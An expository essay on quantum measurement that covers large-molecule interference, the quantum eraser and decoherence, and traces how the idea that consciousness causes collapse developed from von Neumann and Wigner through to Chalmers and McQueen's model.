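If contact with the surroundings is what removes interference, large objects should still interfere when they are cold and isolated enough. The heaviest objects to have done so are clusters of sodium metal, in a Vienna experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) gives their average mass as about 172,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), which is more than the mass of a typical antibody. Each cluster contained more than 7,000 atoms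 and was about 8 nanometres across.

The team formed the clusters in gas at 77 kelvin and sent them through three gratings made of ultraviolet light, spaced nearly a metre apart. Each cluster's position was spread over more than ten times the cluster's diameter. The interference fringes had a visibility of about 10%.

Particles that obey classical physics can also form stripes after passing through three gratings, so stripes alone don't prove interference here. The researchers therefore varied the power of the second grating and compared the visibility of the stripes with the quantum and classical predictions. After they scaled both predictions by 0.78 to allow for vibrations and other imperfections, the visibility followed the quantum prediction and clearly missed the classical one. Clusters of 400,000 to a million daltons produced clearer stripes, with a visibility of 66%, but the two theories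 predict nearly the same pattern at those masses, so these stripes don't count towards the record.

A sodium cluster is still tiny compared with a paperclip or a cat, so the experiment can't rule out a limit to superposition at some larger size. But it narrows the range of theories in which superpositions of large objects break down by themselves.

### Uncertainty and the "observer effect"

People often explain these results by saying that measuring a thing disturbs it. This disturbance, called the observer effect, also occurs outside quantum mechanics. A cold thermometer cools the soup, and a tyre gauge lets out a little air. Even in these cases the word "observer" is misleading, because the instrument causes the disturbance.

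Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits which quantum states are possible by setting a minimum for the combined spread in position and momentum. To check it, a physicist can prepare many particles in the same state, then measure only the position of half of them and only the momentum of the rest. The two spreads obey the limit even though no particle undergoes both measurements, so the limit can't come from measurements of one quantity disturbing the other.

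The two ideas became mixed early on. In 1927 Heisenberg illustrated his uncertainty relation with a microscope in which the light used to see an electron also changes its momentum. Textbooks later explained the double slit similarly, saying that any attempt to see the path disturbs the particle enough to blur the fringes. Measurements usually disturb things, and physicists have derived separate relations between an instrument's accuracy and the disturbance it causes, although they disagree about how to define disturbance.

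In the experiment by Dürr, Nonn and Rempe, however, the microwave pulses disturbed the atoms' paths by only about a ten-thousandth of the distance between fringes. That was far too little to wash out the fringes, yet they still vanished. *Critique of Quantum Optical Experimental Refutations of Bohr's Principle of Complementarity* (2014) concludes that entanglement removed them, not Heisenberg's uncertainty relation. Englert's proof supports this, since it doesn't use that relation.

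Uncertainty can explain the loss in some cases. In the single-atom experiments, both explanations give the same visibility. Cheng and colleagues calculate it by averaging the factor e^(2ikx) over the atom's possible positions x, where k is 2π divided by the light's wavelength. This average describes Bohr's blur, in which an uncertain position shifts the fringes by an uncertain amount. It is also exactly the overlap between the atom's two recoil states. Bohr's argument was correct for a screen that recoils, and the overlap rule covers both that case and detectors that hardly push the particle.

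### Does the quantum eraser change the past?

Popular writers probably cite the delayed-choice quantum eraser more often than any other experiment as evidence that observation can affect the past. In *A Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser* (2000), Kim, Yu and colleagues shone a laser through a double slit onto two regions of a crystal, 0.7 millimetres apart. Occasionally, one region or the other converted a laser photon into an entangled pair. One photon of the pair went to a detector that moved across the area where interference fringes might form. The other travelled about 2.5 metres further and reached a set of beam-splitters and detectors about 8 nanoseconds later.

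Two of the detectors the twin could reach revealed which region the pair came from. The other two stood behind a beam-splitter that combined the routes from both regions, so a click in either did not show which region it was. Physicists say these detectors "erase" the path information. When the team selected the first photons whose twins had reached one of the eraser detectors, they saw fringes, but they saw none when they selected those whose twins had reached one of the other two.

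So it can seem that what happened to the twin determined whether the first photon had behaved as a wave or a particle, even though the first photon had been registered 8 nanoseconds earlier. The paper encourages this reading by stating that the twin can erase or mark path information "even after the registration" of the first photon.

Each of the two eraser detectors picks out a different set of fringes, and the bright bands of one set fall on the dark bands of the other. Apart from a common factor, one pattern is cos² of an angle and the other is sin² of the same angle, so they always add up to 1. The first detector by itself therefore records no fringes, whatever happens to the twins. Fringes appear only when someone uses the twins' results to sort the first detector's clicks into groups.

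Badhan, Pranvi and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard Quantum Mechanical Treatment to Rationalize the Delayed-Choice Quantum Eraser*, work through a simpler version based on the two-path experiment. The first photon goes to D1 or D2, as before, and its twin later goes to one of four other detectors. The squared amplitudes in their final state give these probabilities:

| Where the twin goes | First photon at D1 | First photon at D2 |
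|---|---|---|
| D3 (reveals the path) | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| D4 (reveals the path) | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| D5 (erases the path) | 1/4 | 0 |
| D6 (erases the path) | 0 | 1/4 |
| All twins together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first photon is always detected at D2 when its twin went to D6, as in the original experiment with no path detectors, and always at D1 when its twin went to D5. The bottom row shows no interference.

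We can also read the table forwards in time. If the first photon has arrived at D1, its twin will never reach D6. It has a 50% chance of reaching D5 and a 25% chance each of reaching D3 and D4. These correlations come from the entangled state the photons started in, and they don't depend on which photon is detected first. The "delayed choice" in the experiment of 2000 was a beam-splitter sending each twin one way or the other at random, with no person choosing.

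Some physicists object even to the word "erase". Ruth Kastner, whose argument Badhan and colleagues report, says that the first photon never had any path information to lose. Dah-Wei Chiou is more sympathetic to the word. In *Delayed-choice quantum erasers and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox* (2022), he accepts that the eraser has the same mathematics as a standard experiment on pairs of entangled spins, but thinks it raises a separate conceptual puzzle because we naturally picture the photon leaving from one place or the other. The puzzle concerns that picture of the path, and the data do not require any change to an event that has already happened.

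### What decoherence leaves unexplained

Decoherence removes interference, but it doesn't select a result. After a detector has recorded a particle's path and the surroundings have recorded the detector's reading, the joint state is

(|L⟩|d_L⟩|E_L⟩ + |R⟩|d_R⟩|E_R⟩)/√2

where |E_L⟩ and |E_R⟩ are the states of the air, light and everything else that carries a trace of the reading. Both results are still there, with the same weights as before, as the linearity of the Schrödinger equation requires.

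For any measurement on the particle alone, this state gives the same probabilities as a coin that has already landed under a cup. These matching probabilities don't mean that the particle is already in one state or the other, as erasure shows. *Atom Interferometers* (2007) describes a later experiment in which Dürr and Rempe stored the path in an atom's internal state and then measured that state in a way that couldn't reveal the path. Sorting the atoms by the result brought back the full contrast of the fringes. If each atom had already been in just one of the two combined states of path and record, no sorting could have produced fringes.

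To do the same with a paperclip, an experimenter would have to capture every photon and molecule that carried part of the record and measure them all together in exactly the right way. No one will manage this, so treating the results as alternatives is safe in practice. Bell objected that this doesn't justify replacing "and" with "or", that is, treating a state that contains both results as if it contained only one.

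Decoherence solves part of the problem. It explains why large objects seem to have definite positions. Collisions depend on where an object is, so superpositions of different places lose their interference fastest. It also explains why Schrödinger's cat would never show any visible sign of being in a superposition, even in a sealed chamber, because its condition continually leaves traces in the air and the walls.

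Someone who thinks consciousness causes collapse can still say that the cat, the air and the walls remain in a joint superposition until somebody becomes aware of the result. None of these experiments refutes that view, because it predicts the same fringes. They do refute the more popular claim that interference disappears because someone looks.

Many physicists think the remaining gap matters less than Bell thought. Some think it is enough that the theory gives the right probabilities for every record anyone could check.

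The philosopher Richard Healey offers a more developed reply in *Quantum decoherence in a pragmatist view* (2012), using the hot-molecule experiment as an example. For Healey, people use a quantum state to work out what to expect, and the state does not describe the system. They use decoherence to judge when a statement such as "the molecule is at this point on the last grating" is meaningful enough to have a probability. If the state doesn't describe two coexisting results, there is no need to explain how two results become one. Much as in Bohr's view, however, the theory doesn't explain how a particular result comes about. Decoherence is also a matter of degree, so there is no sharp point at which such statements become meaningful.

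Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation take the joint state literally and accept that both results happen. For them, decoherence explains why the two results no longer affect each other, and nothing needs to select one. But they have to explain what it means for a result to have a probability of 1/2 when it is certain to occur.

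## Where did the idea that consciousness causes collapse come from?

Step 3 of the popular argument, that consciousness produces the definite results people find, predates the popular writers who use it. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-American physicist who shared the Nobel Prize in 1963, defended a version of it in 1961 and gave it up around 1980. He built on an analysis of measurement that John von Neumann had published in 1932. Many writers have since credited von Neumann with the idea, although he wrote very little about consciousness.

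### Von Neumann's chain

Bohr insisted on describing instruments in classical terms, but von Neumann treated them as quantum systems like any other. He stated the Schrödinger equation and the collapse rule side by side and admitted that the "how" of collapse "remains unexplained for the present". He returned to the problem in his last chapter.

Von Neumann's example is a temperature reading. A physicist can stop at the thermometer and say that the observer reads it. She can also calculate how light travels from the mercury to the observer's eye and forms an image on the retina, and with better knowledge of physiology she could follow the chemical changes in the optic nerve and brain. Von Neumann wrote, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Locating the Heisenberg/von Neumann "Cut" (the Schnitt)*, that however far she goes, at some point she must say "and this is perceived by the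 observer."

A physicist can therefore apply the collapse rule to the measured system, to the thermometer or to the eye. Von Neumann proved that this choice doesn't affect the predictions for the system. If it did, the theory would be inconsistent.

A system with two states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, is enough to show why. Let its state be 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, so that an instrument finds |0⟩ with probability 0.36 and |1⟩ with probability 0.64. As in the example of the lamp and the photograph, these probabilities don't depend on where collapse happens. A later measurement that is sensitive to interference is a harder test. Suppose that, after the instrument has measured the system, someone checks whether the system is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Without the instrument, the probability of finding it in that state would be (0.6 + 0.8)²/2 = 0.98.

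If collapse happens at the system, the system is now in |0⟩ or |1⟩. Either state gives a yes half the time, so the probability is 0.36/2 + 0.64/2 = 0.5. If collapse happens later, the instrument first becomes entangled with the system:

0.6|0⟩|m₀⟩ + 0.8|1⟩|m₁⟩

Here |m₀⟩ and |m₁⟩ are the instrument's two readings. Their overlap is zero, so the two amplitudes can't add, and the probability of a yes is again (0.6² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.5. Including the observer's eye or brain adds one more factor to each term but doesn't change this probability.

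The same holds for every later measurement on the system alone, but not for measurements on the system and instrument together. A test of whether the pair is in exactly the entangled state above would always give yes if no collapse had happened yet, but only 54% of the time (0.36² + 0.64²) if one had. The place of collapse is therefore detectable in principle, although nobody can perform this test on a pair that includes an ordinary laboratory instrument, let alone a person.

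### What von Neumann wrote about the mind

Von Neumann held that perception is new relative to the physical world and not reducible to it. But he thought science must be able to describe perception *as if* it took place in the physical world, by matching each part of it with a process in ordinary space. He called this requirement the principle of psycho-physical parallelism. For example, when an observer sees the mercury at 20 degrees, her brain must be in a corresponding state. This is why the dividing line can move as far into the body as one likes. The principle doesn't imply that the mind has any effect on matter.

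In *Between Myth and History*, the philosopher Federico Laudisa (2025) argues that von Neumann was agnostic about what collapse is. He finds that von Neumann discusses consciousness on only four of his book's 445 pages. Laudisa's main argument comes from the proof. If collapse were a physical event, it would happen at a particular link in the chain, yet von Neumann treated the choice of link as a convention.

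According to Laudisa, later writers supplied the stronger view, sometimes contradicting their own reading of von Neumann. In 1963 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony observed that von Neumann says "almost nothing" about the observer's consciousness, but by the end of the same article he was attributing to von Neumann an explanation of collapse by the observer's subjective experience. In 1974 the historian Max Jammer called von Neumann "rather reticent" and then concluded, within a few lines, that collapse can occur only in consciousness. In *The Problem of Measurement in Quantum Mechanics* (1964), the physicist Josef Jauch was already trying to do without von Neumann's "ultimate observer".

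These readers could cite passages from von Neumann. He applied the Schrödinger equation to the observed part of the world, and collapse to its interaction with the observing part. He also wrote that we learn from experience only that an observer has made "a certain (subjective) observation", never that a physical quantity has a certain value. Jammer reasoned that, since the line between the two parts can be moved through the observer's whole body, everything physical can go on the observed side, where the Schrödinger equation holds. On this reasoning, only consciousness is left as a place for collapse.

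But the line can also go between the atom and the counter, and by the same reasoning collapse would happen in the counter. Von Neumann's proof applies equally to every position, so it gives no reason to prefer the last one.

Laudisa's argument also has a gap. The proof doesn't rule out a physical collapse, because collapse could be a real event at one particular link even if no measurement on the system would reveal which. Von Neumann's own text supports Laudisa better, since von Neumann admitted there that he couldn't yet explain collapse and never said that the mind causes it. Still, the chain von Neumann described ends in perception and has no other natural stopping place, so anyone who wanted collapse to be a real event was likely to look for it there.

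### London and Bauer

In 1939 the physicists Fritz London and Edmond Bauer published a short book in French that presented von Neumann's theory more simply. They put the observer into the quantum state along with the object and the apparatus:

c₁|s₁⟩|A₁⟩|O₁⟩ + c₂|s₂⟩|A₂⟩|O₂⟩ + …

London and Bauer wrote that the observer differs from the object and the apparatus because she has a "faculty of introspection" and can say of herself, "I am in this state." They held that "only the consciousness of an 'I'" gives the object a new wave function, rather than a mysterious interaction with the apparatus. This "I" can step out of the old description and "set up a new objectivity".

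Most readers have taken London and Bauer to mean that consciousness selects one term of the superposition. Primas and Esfeld (1997) write in *A Critical Review of Wigner's Work on the Conceptual Foundations* that London and Bauer "unmistakably" gave consciousness that power.

Since 2002 the philosopher Steven French has argued that this misses where the vocabulary comes from. London's view of physics owed something to Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. Husserl held that objects and the consciousness of them are inseparable. French reads "setting up a new objectivity" as reflecting on one's experience and judging that one thing rather than another is the case.

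In *Wave Function Realism and the Mathematization of Nature*, Wiltsche and Berghofer (2026) compare the observer to an experienced driver who attends to the traffic as a whole until a strange noise makes her stop and notice exactly what she is doing. On this account, the Schrödinger equation holds throughout, the mind exerts no force, and the observer does not influence which result she finds.

The wording fits this reading fairly well, since London and Bauer wrote of *attributing* a new wave function to the object, which people do when they make a judgement. But their sentence also contrasts consciousness with the apparatus as if the two were rival causes, so physicists who hadn't read Husserl could easily take it to mean that consciousness causes collapse. Even on the phenomenological reading, if the Schrödinger equation still holds for the observer, the joint state still contains every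 result, and her act of reflection doesn't explain why she finds one in particular.

### Wigner's friend

In his 1961 essay "Remarks on the Mind-Body Question", Wigner wrote that physicists could not formulate quantum mechanics consistently "without reference to the consciousness". In support, he quoted Heisenberg's remark that the laws of quantum theory deal with our knowledge of particles. As Laudisa points out, Wigner, unlike Heisenberg, treated "knowledge" and "consciousness" as the same thing.

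The essay's main argument is a thought experiment. An object in a superposition may or may not give off a flash, and a friend of Wigner's looks to see whether it does. Applying the Schrödinger equation to both, Wigner writes their joint state as

α|flash⟩|friend saw it⟩ + β|no flash⟩|friend saw nothing⟩

Wigner asks the friend whether there was a flash and gets a plain yes or no, with the probabilities that the Born rule predicts. He then asks about the friend's state of mind before the question, and the friend replies that he already knew. If the superposition had been the true description, Wigner argued, his friend would have been "in a state of suspended animation" until he answered. The argument in full runs roughly as follows:

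1. If the Schrödinger equation applies to the friend, he and the object are in a superposition until Wigner asks.
2. The friend has a definite experience before Wigner asks.
3. Nobody can have a definite experience while in such a superposition.
4. So the Schrödinger equation does not apply to the friend.
5. It does apply to an inanimate object in his place, such as a single atom.
6. So the friend's consciousness makes the difference.

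Wigner concluded that the equations of motion are "grossly non-linear if conscious beings enter the picture". Under non-linear equations, the parts of a superposition no longer develop independently, and one of them can replace the others.

Few people would deny that the friend had a definite experience. Wigner thought that denying it came close to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

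The next claim, that a superposition would rule out such an experience, is weaker. A friend who saw the flash would say "I already knew", and so would a friend who saw nothing. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, a friend in a superposition of the two would also be certain to say it. The equation therefore predicts the reply that persuaded Wigner, so the reply can't be evidence against it.

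Hugh Everett, whose work led to the many-worlds interpretation, had told much the same story five years earlier in a draft of his doctoral thesis. Lawrence (2025), in *The original Wigner's-Friend scenarios*, compares the two versions. In Everett's version, observer A makes a measurement in a sealed room and writes the result in a notebook. Observer B later comes in, reads the notebook and expects thanks for having made the result definite. A answers that he already knew the result, and adds that a third observer could make the same claim about B. Everett concluded that nothing collapses, and that each part of the superposition contains an observer who is aware of only one result.

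Everett's answer requires both experiences to exist. Wigner's argument needs the further assumption that there is only one experience. Most people find this obvious, but the friend's testimony can't establish it.

Wigner's argument also assumes that the quantum state describes the friend, but elsewhere in the same essay he denied that it does. He called the wave function "a convenient summary" of the past impressions that still matter for predicting future ones. If so, the superposition summarises what Wigner knows. The friend was never in suspended animation, and he has a different summary because he knows more. Part of the puzzle remains, because the two summaries give different predictions for a joint measurement on the friend and the object, much as the two treatments of the instrument gave 100% and 54%. More recent versions of the thought experiment make use of that disagreement.

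Even if the Schrödinger equation fails somewhere between the atom and the friend, it need not fail at his consciousness. The friend differs from the atom in other ways too. He is heavier, warmer and more complicated, and he keeps permanent records. A failure at the counter or in his retina would explain his answers just as well.

Wigner favored consciousness as the cause of collapse because of his philosophy. As Primas and Esfeld explain, he thought that the contents of consciousness are the primary reality and that physical objects are constructions people use to connect their impressions. Someone who believes this has no reason to look for collapse earlier in the chain.

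They also object that the view conflicts with laboratory practice. Computers often store and process data before anyone looks at them, and scientists date prehistoric events by radioactive decays that they take to have happened long ago. This doesn't refute Wigner, because von Neumann's proof implies that the stored data would look the same whether collapse happened at recording or when someone looked. But Wigner had to accept consequences such as a computer archive staying in a superposition until somebody opens a file.

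The physicist Michael Nauenberg asks whose mind causes the collapse when two people look at the same photographic film at once (*Critique of "Quantum Enigma"*, 2007). Wigner could answer that either mind can cause it, since everyone finds the same result afterward. That answer is consistent, but no ordinary observation could show which mind was responsible.

Wigner offered no equation for how consciousness changes a quantum state, though others have since tried to write one. He wrote in a closing passage, which appears on the physicist Fabrice Laussy's web page *Wigner61a*, that earlier speculations on the subject had turned out to be wrong or unprovable, and that he "would not be greatly surprised" if his own did too.

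### How the view became "orthodox", and why Wigner left it

In a 1963 paper, Wigner traced what he called "the orthodox view" of measurement from Heisenberg through von Neumann to London and Bauer, and mentioned Bohr's complementarity only in a footnote. The historian Olival Freire interprets this as a fight over the legacy of the theory's founders (*Orthodoxy and Heterodoxy in the Research on the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, 2005). Bohr and von Neumann had both died by then, and Léon Rosenfeld, Bohr's former assistant, led the opposition. "Orthodox" was already a common name for Bohr's view, but Wigner used it for a line of thought that he himself had extended to include a role for the mind. This probably helps explain why so many people believe that the Copenhagen interpretation gives consciousness a special role.

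Wigner gave up the idea gradually, for two reasons. One was solipsism. The friend argument was supposed to avoid it by allowing the friend's mind to cause collapse too. Yet in 1964 Wigner wrote that collapse happens when a result enters "my consciousness, since I am the only observer". According to Primas and Esfeld, he wrote in 1973 of wanting a less solipsistic theory, and in 1977 he hoped for a deeper one that would "let us admit that the world really exists". By 1983 he thought that avoiding solipsism meant not treating observation as a basic concept. He wrote that physicists should try to use quantum mechanics to describe everyone's observations, including those of animals.

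The other reason was that large objects are never isolated. The Heidelberg physicist Dieter Zeh based his 1970 paper *On the Interpretation of Measurement in Quantum Theory* on this fact, and Freire reports that Wigner supported it. Like Schrödinger's cat, the friend leaves traces in the air around him, so the superposition Wigner wrote down for the friend and the object alone is no longer correct.

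Wigner first expressed doubts about treating measuring instruments as isolated quantum systems in 1978. Five years later he concluded that quantum mechanics is "not applicable to the description of the detailed behavior of macroscopic bodies". In 1984 he wrote that Zeh's paper had convinced him. If quantum mechanics fails for the instrument, von Neumann's chain ends before it reaches a mind, and consciousness is not needed to cause collapse.

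Zeh drew nearly the opposite conclusion and kept the Schrödinger equation for everything, including the surroundings. Decoherence doesn't select a result, so his work didn't disprove Wigner's old view, but it did undermine the assumption that objects are isolated, which had made the friend argument look simple.

### Wheeler's participatory universe

Popular writers also often cite John Wheeler, Wigner's colleague at Princeton, for the idea that observers create reality. From the 1970s on, Wheeler argued that the universe is "participatory". In his view, an experimenter chooses what to measure, and there is no fact about the result until some physical process has recorded it. He wrote that no elementary phenomenon is a phenomenon "until it is an observed (or registered) phenomenon".

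He used this principle to describe the cosmos as a "self-excited circuit", in which the universe gives rise to observers and their observations help make the universe definite, including its distant past. He also suggested that the laws of physics emerge statistically from countless such observations ("law without law"), and that the basic building blocks of the world might be yes-or-no answers ("it from bit").

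*Generalised Proper Time and the Universal Bootstrap* (2023) compares the influence on the past in Wheeler's circuit with the influence that some people infer from delayed-choice experiments. But those experiments don't require any change to past events, so they give the circuit little support. Wheeler was speculating about what a future theory might look like, and he never turned the circuit into a theory that makes predictions.

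Wheeler did not think that a quantum event needs a mind to make it definite. The words "or registered" mean that a counter or a photographic plate is enough, and Nauenberg quotes Wheeler's warning in "Law without law" that "consciousness has nothing whatsoever to do with quantum processes". He also regarded consciousness as a product of blind physical forces, according to *A Participatory Universe of J. A. Wheeler as an Intentional Correlate* (2013).

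Some of Wheeler's other statements suggest the opposite. In a passage that appears in *Contextual completeness and a classification scheme for theories* (2015), he wrote that we could not even imagine a universe that did not contain observers somewhere, for some stretch of time. *Local and Global Properties of the World* presents him as giving human beings an active part in the origin of the universe. These statements are consistent with the others if registration makes an event definite and communities of observers give it meaning, a role that Wheeler did assign to them. But he used the word "observer" for both roles, which made him easy to misread.

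In their book *Quantum Enigma*, the physicists Bruce Rosenblum and Fred Kuttner attribute one such misreading to the astronomer Martin Rees, quoting him as saying, "The universe exists because we are aware of it." When Nauenberg asked Rees about the line, Rees was perplexed and called it "rather 'Wheelerish'". An editor at *New Scientist* had apparently written it in 1987 as a caption for a copy of Wheeler's drawing of the self-excited circuit. The drawing comes from the same work as Wheeler's warning about consciousness.

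## Could consciousness cause collapse after all?

Wigner gave up the view that consciousness causes collapse, but his reasons did not refute it. If collapse is a physical event that only minds cause, some experiment should give different results than it would if collapse happened earlier or never. It is difficult to find one that anybody could carry out.

### What the view predicts

Suppose a detector in a sealed room records which of two paths a photon takes, and no conscious creature has any contact with the detector. If consciousness causes collapse, the photon and the detector stay in a superposition of both results until somebody looks. A physicist who could measure the two together in the right way would then find interference between the results. She would find none if the detector caused collapse by itself. In practice, decoherence hides any interference, so the two cases look the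 same.

Even a successful test of this kind would show only that detectors don't cause collapse. Showing that minds cause it would require putting a conscious creature inside the apparatus. In *Can we Falsify the Consciousness-Causes-Collapse Hypothesis in Quantum Mechanics?*, De Barros and Oas (2016) describe such an experiment with a cockroach, which sees well in dim light and learns readily, and they assume for the sake of argument that it is conscious.

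The experimenter trains the cockroach to move its left antenna when a single photon reaches its left eye, and its right antenna when one reaches its right eye. She then seals it in a box with a device that sends a new photon out of exit A if the left antenna moves and out of exit B if the right antenna moves. She sends in a photon in an equal superposition of going to the left eye and going to the right. If nothing in the box causes collapse, the new photon should come out in a superposition of the two exits, and bringing the two paths together should produce interference. If the cockroach's mind causes collapse, the new photon leaves by one exit or the other and there is no interference.

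The outgoing photon can interfere only if nothing in the box carries a record of which eye received the first one, so the cockroach has to return to the same quantum state whichever antenna it moved. De Barros and Oas estimate that about 10²⁰ atoms are involved in seeing the photon and moving the antenna. Even if the two final states of each atom had an overlap of 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, multiplying the overlaps would give a fringe visibility of only about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³. The experimenter would see no fringes whether or not cockroaches cause collapse.

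Cooling would help, and physicists have proposed putting bacteria and even tardigrades (tiny animals that survive extreme cold) into superpositions close to absolute zero. But a tardigrade at that temperature can't respond to anything and is presumably not conscious. De Barros and Oas conclude that the view is unfalsifiable for all practical purposes. That seems right for warm animals, though it would not hold for a conscious computer, if one is possible.

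Yu and Nikolić (2010), in *Quantum mechanics needs no consciousness (and the other way around)*, argued that existing results already count against the view that consciousness causes collapse. They relied on the quantum eraser, in which one photon of an entangled pair carries a record of the other's path. They reasoned that if only consciousness causes collapse, the photon whose path is recorded should form interference fringes as long as nobody is aware of the record. De Barros and Oas point out that no fringes form in that arrangement under any interpretation, because the entanglement alone removes them.

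If consciousness causes collapse, the effect might also be detectable in the brain. According to *The Nine Lives of Schroedinger's Cat*, a particle in the brain would briefly disobey the Schrödinger equation when a mind measured its position, and measurements of its momentum just before and just after could reveal the change. But the surrounding molecules constantly jostle the particle, so an experimenter would first have to account for every collision.

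### Objections and replies

Because experiments don't decide whether consciousness causes collapse, most of the argument has been about whether the view is believable. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025), a review of recent work, calls it "historically relevant but discredited". That fairly describes its standing among physicists, but some of the usual objections are weaker than they look.

The best-known objection, made in Bell's joke about the single-celled creature and the PhD, is that the universe existed for billions of years before there were minds. In 1989 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose sharpened it. Conscious life evolved through particular mutations, many of them presumably quantum events, and if consciousness causes collapse, none of them had definitely happened until a conscious being existed. A supporter can reply that the early universe was in a vast superposition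 of histories, some of which led to life, and that the first mind collapsed it to one of those. The fossils would look exactly as they do. This is strange but consistent, and many cosmologists already accept superpositions of large things in the early universe.

In 1963 Abner Shimony raised the question of why different observers agree. Suppose that Alice and Bob both read the same counter. Before any collapse, their joint state is

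(1/√2) × [fired, Alice saw it fire, Bob saw it fire] + (1/√2) × [silent, Alice saw nothing, Bob saw nothing]

Neither part of the superposition contains a disagreement between the two people, so they will agree whichever of them causes the collapse. This reply works only if one person's awareness changes the state of everything entangled with it, including the other person, however far away. That is a difficulty because, in relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which person looked first. Some version of this difficulty arises in every theory with a physical collapse, whether or not consciousness causes it.

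A third complaint, from David Albert, is that the word "conscious" has no precise meaning, so a theory in which physical behaviour depends on consciousness makes no definite predictions. The philosophers David Chalmers, who named the hard problem of consciousness, and Kelvin McQueen reply in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) that the word can be precise if it means having any experience at all. They say we don't know which physical systems have experience, and that different answers would give different predictions. This is a good answer to Albert if somebody supplies a theory of which systems have experience, but Wigner did not supply one.

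Many people also reject the view because it seems to require dualism, the position that mind and matter are fundamentally different. Chalmers and McQueen answer that it doesn't have to, since consciousness could be a complicated physical property that triggers collapse. They also point out that physicists tend to dismiss consciousness-caused collapse because it is dualist, while philosophers tend to dismiss dualism because physics leaves no gap for a non-physical mind to fill. But collapse, if it happens, is such a gap, so neither argument has much force against someone who holds both views.

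Finally, other interpretations give minds no role in collapse. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, for example, particles always have definite positions and a measurement is an ordinary physical interaction. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, argue that this theory can account for quantum phenomena without putting the observer at the centre of the world. Chalmers and McQueen argue that if the existence of rivals were a reason to reject an interpretation, it would be a reason to reject all of them. This is a fair defence of the view that consciousness might cause collapse, but it doesn't support the popular argument, which presents the role of consciousness as something quantum mechanics has established.

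### Why a mind could never wake up

Chalmers and McQueen wanted to know whether anyone could turn the idea that consciousness causes collapse into a proper theory. They think the hard part is writing down a law for how consciousness does this. They don't endorse the idea, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation.

They start from Wigner's remark that a superposition of conscious states is absurd. Suppose a law of nature prevents consciousness from being in a superposition. When a person reads a detector, the superposition spreads to the detector, her eye and the early visual parts of her brain, as the Schrödinger equation requires. When it reaches the brain states that go with experience, it would produce a superposition of two experiences. The law forbids that, so everything in the chain collapses together, with the probabilities given by the Born rule.

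This version is simple, and it fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, named after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is impossible. Under the Schrödinger equation a system can't jump from one state to a completely distinct one. It has to pass through superpositions of the two. Take a brain that would go smoothly from asleep to awake over some period. After a small part of that period its state is

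cos θ × [asleep] + sin θ × [awake]

where θ grows steadily from 0° to 90°. A collapse at this point returns the brain to [asleep] with probability cos²θ, which is very close to 1 when θ is small, and the process starts again. If collapse happens N times at equal intervals, the chance that the brain is still asleep after every one of them is cos²(90°/N) multiplied by itself N times. For 10 collapses it is 78%, for 100 it is 97.6%, and for 1,000 it is 99.8%. A strict ban on superpositions amounts to continuous collapse, so the chance becomes 100%. Nobody could ever wake from a nap, and in a universe that began without consciousness none could ever appear.

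### The repair

To avoid this, Chalmers and McQueen let consciousness enter superpositions but make them unstable. They borrow the mathematics from the physicist Philip Pearle, who had proposed that superpositions of large masses collapse gradually by themselves. Pearle compared the process to two gamblers who start with $60 and $40 and bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one runs out of money. The first gambler wins everything 60% of the time. In the same way, the squared amplitudes of a superposition fluctuate at random, always adding up to 1, until one of them reaches 1. A result that starts with a squared amplitude of 0.6 becomes the outcome with probability 0.6, which matches the Born rule.

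Pearle's law also needs a quantity for the collapse to act on. Chalmers and McQueen take this quantity from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. In this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it carries information as a whole beyond what its parts carry separately. Tononi calls the amount of this integrated information Φ (phi). A camera with a million light sensors can distinguish an enormous number of scenes, but each sensor works alone, so the camera as a whole adds no information. The theory is controversial, and Chalmers and McQueen use it mainly because it is one of the few theories of consciousness with any mathematics.

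Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, built on early presentations by Chalmers and McQueen to develop a version in which Φ itself collapses. They stress that their model is compatible with materialism, since Φ is a physical property. But suppose a person in a dark room looks at a screen in a superposition of green and blue. Seeing green and seeing blue presumably involve the same amount of consciousness, so Φ is not in a superposition of different values, nothing collapses, and she goes on seeing both. Okon and Sebastián reply that the two colours would soon affect her surroundings differently, and through them her brain, so the two values of Φ would almost never be exactly equal. Chalmers and McQueen aren't convinced, and it seems odd for her experience of a colour to depend on such accidental differences.

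Their own model avoids the problem by using another quantity from Tononi's theory, the Q-shape ("qualia shape"), which describes the structure of an experience as well as the amount of consciousness. Experiences of green and blue have different Q-shapes. The more two Q-shapes differ, the faster a superposition of them collapses. In this model, consciousness can arise in a universe that starts without it. A brain state that goes with experience appears in the superposition with a tiny amplitude, and collapse nearly always removes it. After enough repetitions, the superposition collapses to the conscious state instead.

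This repair creates two problems. The rate of collapse has to be slow enough to let people wake up and fast enough to give them definite experiences, but the theory doesn't determine the rate. Worse, the model permits superpositions of conscious states, which Wigner had called absurd, and avoiding them was the reason for bringing in consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen favor the view that such a state would be an unfamiliar kind of experience, usually too brief or too faint to notice. It would differ from double vision, because a person with double vision can report seeing two things, while a person in a superposition would report seeing only one. (Shimony had made a related point about blurred vision and indecision in 1963.) Chalmers and McQueen admit that it isn't clear that such an experience is possible, and they count this as a significant drawback.

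Even if the model is right, it gives the mind less power than popular writers want. The Born rule fixes the probabilities, so a person's consciousness makes one result definite but doesn't influence which one. Chalmers and McQueen accept that this is a kind of dice-rolling. They mention a variant in which acts of will bias the odds towards intelligent choices, but don't find it attractive.

### Testing it on a quantum computer

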